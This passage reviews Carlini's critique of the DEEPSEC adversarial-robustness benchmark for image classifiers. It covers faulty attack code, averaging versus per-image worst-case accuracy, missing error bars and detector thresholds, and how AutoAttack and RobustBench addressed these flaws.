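The same results also pass the check that iterative attacks should be stronger than one-step attacks, with 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD against 30.4% for FGSM. But the faulty FGSM code made this check easier to pass. Comparing two attacks can fail to reveal a fault when both are too weak, or when the fault is in the one expected to be weaker.

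Carlini points to a separate DEEPSEC table in which an MNIST attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. The best available attack would do at least as well at 0.6, because every image allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6. FGSM can easily do worse, because it moves every pixel by the full budget even when a smaller change would work better. So a correctly coded attack can produce this result if it is a poor choice for the test.

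### The same kind of error since DEEPSEC

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published another paper whose results depended on faulty evaluation code. The paper proposed Sabre, a defense that filters an input to remove adversarial noise before classification. In *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses* (2024), Carlini showed that the published results had clear signs of misleading gradients and traced the problem to a bug in the evaluation code. When he corrected one line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

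Sabre's authors responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in that version, and when he changed one more line, robust accuracy fell below the baseline's. They changed the defense again after he posted his paper, and he reduced its robust accuracy to 0% again by disabling one line during the attack.

The Sabre bug was more damaging than the errors Carlini found in DEEPSEC's attacks. It was in a direct test of a single defense, and fixing it removed all the robustness that the test had measured. Correcting DEEPSEC's FGSM would change the images in a replay test, with an uncertain effect on each defense's score. Direct attacks therefore need the same checks as replayed ones.

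In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues later compared gradient-based attacks on a much larger scale, testing more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. They gave each attack the same limit on how often it could query the model or compute gradients. For every image, they took the smallest successful change that any attack had found, then scored each attack by how close it came to those minimums across the whole set.

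Only a few implementations did consistently well. Cinà and colleagues also found programming problems that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all. A benchmark that names an attack but not its library and version therefore leaves out details that can change the result.

Their scoring method runs all the attacks on the same models, which avoids the difficulty Carlini had with BIM and PGD, where the only reference figures came from other networks. It would have shown that DEEPSEC's FGSM was faulty as soon as someone added a working version to the pool. However, the standard is only as good as the best attack in the pool, so if every attack misses the same weakness, they can all score well.

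## Turning many test results into a verdict

DEEPSEC's main results table for CIFAR-10 has a column for each of the ten defenses that output a class. Its 19 rows cover 16 attacks, some of them with more than one setting. Each cell gives the share of replayed images that the defended model classified correctly. DEEPSEC ranked the defenses by the average of each column, which put NAT first with 82.2%. Carlini objects to averaging, whatever images are used, because he sees worst-case analysis as a key difference between security and ordinary fault tolerance.

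### Averages and worst cases

Region-based classification, which classifies many points around an image and takes a vote, has an average accuracy of 26.1%. Its accuracy is about 90% against some L2 attacks but about 0% against most L∞ attacks. An attacker who tries a few of these attacks will soon find one that almost always works, so for security purposes the defense's accuracy is close to 0%.

The average also depends on which attacks the evaluator included. Adding five more L2 attacks that fail 90% of the time would raise this defense's average to 39.4% without making it any safer.

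Averaging test results makes sense when no attacker is choosing the most damaging one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced public leaderboards for robust image classifiers. Some of them cover image changes that can occur naturally, without an attacker, and these average a model's accuracy over 15 kinds of change at five levels of severity.

For adversarial attacks, they define robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Evaluators therefore run attacks, which can only give an upper limit. Suppose an evaluator runs K attacks on n images, and let cᵢₖ be 1 if the model gets image i right under attack k and 0 if it doesn't. The results can then be summarized in several ways:

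- Average over attacks: (1/K) Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢₖ
- Lowest score under any one attack: minₖ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢₖ
- Worst case for each image: (1/n) Σᵢ minₖ cᵢₖ

The lowest score can't exceed the average, and the per-image worst case can't exceed the lowest score. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, the average and the lowest score are both 50%. But an attacker with both attacks can fool the model on every image, so the correct accuracy is 0%, which only the per-image worst case gives.

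DEEPSEC reports every score in its table, so readers can find each defense's minimum. NAT's lowest score is 52.7%, while PAT, which averages 72.6%, has a low of 18.5%. Using minimums instead of averages increases NAT's lead from 9.6 points to 34.2, even though PAT's PGD training holds up much better under direct attack than NAT's one-step training. The minimum is the right summary, but it is only as informative as the strongest attack in the table, and all 19 rows used images made for a different model. An evaluator has to run the attacks directly on each defense before taking the minimum.

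Minimums also have a drawback, because each one comes from a single row, and a coding error or a small number of images in that row can determine the verdict. An average would dilute the mistake with the other 18 rows.

### Different distances in one average

The table's averages also combine attacks designed for three different distance measures. Carlini explains that a score of 60% would then mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick a distance at random (L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%) and then pick a random attack designed for that distance, which no attacker would do.

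Carlini's percentages are slightly off. The table has 11 L∞ rows, seven L2 rows and one L0 row, or about 58%, 37% and 5%. The error doesn't affect his argument, because no fixed mix would describe an attacker who is free to choose which attack to use.

Some of the attacks also have no limit on how much they can change an image, as Carlini points out in his unfinished draft. They search for the nearest image that the model misclassifies, so they should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the picture into one of a different class. The useful measurement is how much they had to change the image, which a success rate leaves out.

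An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the point where the model's answer flips, so a vote among nearby points can easily flip it back. This may explain why region-based classification, which takes such a vote, scored about 90% against some L2 attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, left an attack of this type out of their tests of randomized defenses for much the same reason. An attacker who knew about the vote could push the image a little further past the point where the answer flips.

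### Comparing attacks on different images

DEEPSEC tested the defenses only on images that had fooled the original model, and some attacks produced more of these images than others. This distorts comparisons between attacks. Carlini uses the results of LLC and ILLC against the PAT defense as his example. LLC takes one step toward the class the model considers least likely, while ILLC takes many.

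| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fooled the original model | 134 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Share of those images that also fooled PAT | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| Number of images that fooled both models | 52 | 163 |

LLC looks more than twice as strong as ILLC by percentage, but ILLC produced three times as many images that fooled both models. DEEPSEC did not report how PAT did on the other 866 LLC images. The 134 DEEPSEC kept are probably unusually easy to attack, since even a weak method worked on them.

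PAT is not the only case. According to Carlini's draft, LLC appears stronger than ILLC on every defense but one, often by more than 20 points. Average accuracy across the defenses is 39.4% under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC.

DEEPSEC already had the data for a fairer comparison. ILLC fooled the original model on all 1,000 images, so its results include altered versions of the same 134 images. Comparing the two attacks on those images alone would have removed the mismatch.

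Comparisons between defenses within one row don't have this problem, because every defense received the same images. The problem takes a different form in the column averages, which count every row equally and so give each of LLC's 134 images about 7.5 times the weight of an ILLC image.

### Missing error bars

DEEPSEC gave no measure of how much its results varied. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Drawing a fresh random sample of 1,000 images each time would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points:

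√(0.327 × 0.673 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015

Even that much variation would be surprising for an attack with no random step. The repository instructions from Ling and colleagues describe selecting the images at random and then saving them, so they don't need to be selected again. Neither the instructions nor the critique explains the variation.

In DEEPSEC's MNIST results, PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time and BIM 75.6%, a gap of 6.8 points. If both attacks varied as much as FGSM did, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so a gap would need to be about 19 points to be clearly distinguished from chance. BIM's 45-point lead over FGSM is large enough, but PGD's lead over BIM is not. Carlini says that many of the comparisons between attacks would not be statistically significant. That is right if the other attacks vary as much as FGSM, but he gives repeated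 runs only for FGSM.

Attacks with random steps can give stable results. Croce and colleagues repeated RobustBench's standard evaluation with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 percentage points. For a CIFAR-10 model with 62.82% robust accuracy, it was 0.016 points, or one or two images out of 10,000. These figures measure only the randomness in the attack. Using a different set of 10,000 test images would typically change the score by about half a point, and retraining the model could change it further.

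### Detectors and the size of the change

DEEPSEC also averaged the results for its three detectors. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input as adversarial if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more adversarial examples but raises more false alarms. Carlini objects in his draft that DEEPSEC adjusted the thresholds separately for each attack, but a real defender has to set a threshold before knowing which attack will come.

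The adjustment was meant to keep the false-alarm rates similar, but they still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. A detector that raises six times as many false alarms will catch more attacks for that reason alone, so the average detection rates don't rank the detectors fairly. This objection is one of the stronger points in the draft, but Carlini left it out of the published critique.

DEEPSEC then tested whether larger changes are easier to detect. In this experiment, an MNIST attacker got past the detectors less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, an anomaly that Carlini's draft traces to FGSM. Because FGSM always uses its whole budget, the experiment measured the effect of making a larger change, not of being allowed to make one.

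DEEPSEC concluded that adversarial examples with larger perturbations are not easier to detect. FGSM is a reasonable attack for testing this because it directly controls the size of the perturbation. But in the MNIST result that Carlini cites, larger perturbations were easier to detect. The conclusion holds at most in the weak sense that detection does not always get easier as FGSM's perturbations grow. Another attack, if allowed larger perturbations, could use them to evade the detector, and this experiment did not test that case.

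A different way of plotting the results avoids the anomaly. In the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM succeeded on each image, then plotted the model's accuracy against ε. An image that fools the model at ε = 0.2 also counts as an error at 0.6, so accuracy cannot rise as ε grows.

### The general conclusions

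In DEEPSEC's own table, region-based classification labeled almost no adversarial examples correctly under most L∞ attacks, which contradicts the paper's broadest conclusion, that all the defenses were "more or less" effective.

Carlini goes further and says that most of the defenses offer 0% robustness against the best known attacks. He cites Athalye and colleagues, but their direct attacks reduced only two of DEEPSEC's defenses to exactly 0%. Other researchers had broken distillation and one-step training. Together, this evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that direct attacks had already defeated many of these defenses.

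DEEPSEC also concluded that L∞ attacks transfer much better than L2 and L0 attacks. Carlini notes in his draft that DEEPSEC had only one L0 attack, JSMA. JSMA's result can't represent a whole class of attacks, especially since it was one of the attacks with faulty code.

Carlini would disregard the tables of security results except for what they show about transfer. On that reading, the results still show that NAT resists replayed images and that adversarial examples transfer between undefended models. The exact rates are less reliable because they depend on the attack code and on the network used to make the images. Croce and colleagues later found that adversarial examples transfer poorly from robust networks to undefended ones.

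### Counting an image as safe only if every attack fails

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, now the standard robustness test for image classifiers, uses the worst case for each image. It runs four attacks directly on the defended model and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. The settings are the same for every defense, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and check their progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the best image found so far. One version uses the standard loss, and the other uses a loss based on this ratio:

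−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score for the correct class, max z_i is the highest score for any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated scores, such as those from defensive distillation, can't make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack applies a variant of this loss to nine wrong classes in turn.

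The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients.

Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the models' inventors had reported for all but one of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The table shows how much the choice of summary matters for three of their CIFAR-10 models, all with an L∞ budget of about 0.031. The averages are calculated from the four separate results.

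| Accuracy under | Defense by Pang and colleagues | Defense by Xiao and colleagues | PGD training by Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD version with standard loss | 89.48% | 39.99% | 44.75% |
| PGD version with ratio loss | 0.00% | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| Average of the four | 31.3% | 43.0% | 46.7% |
| All four, worst case per image | 0.00% | 18.50% | 44.04% |

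The defense by Xiao and colleagues is less than four points behind PGD training on average, but more than 25 points behind in the worst case. Its per-image figure is lower than its score under any single attack because different attacks succeeded on different images.

Croce and colleagues adopted AutoAttack for RobustBench. They keep a separate leaderboard for each distance metric and fix the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the budgets are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, which match the threat models the defenses trained for. The software also raises a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, because this suggests that the measured accuracy may be too high.

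The model by Xiao and colleagues triggered this warning. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced its accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack's result is therefore an upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

Both RobustBench and the benchmark by Dong and colleagues cite Carlini's critique as a guide to what to avoid. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues mention DEEPSEC's averages, its use of threat models the defenses weren't trained for, and its large budgets. Dong and colleagues list the replayed images, the faulty code and the averages. To avoid coding errors, they used the code and trained models supplied by the defenses' inventors. They also plotted accuracy against both the budget and the strength of the attack, so readers can see where one defense overtakes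 another.

Those curves still depend on the attacks used to produce them. Croce and colleagues object that Dong and colleagues left out some of the best attacks and defenses, and in a few cases found a defense to be more robust than its inventors had reported.

According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), RobustBench listed 186 adversarially trained models on four leaderboards by July 2026. AutoAttack was still its standard test. The newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024. The best of them reached 75.28% robust accuracy under L∞ attacks, compared with 66.56% for the leader in 2021 and 44.04% for the original PGD-trained network.

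Bunzel criticizes the field for rarely comparing robust models with undefended ones on clean images, though DEEPSEC did so for its defenses. The top robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Across the leaderboard, robust models score an average of 7.6 points lower than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.
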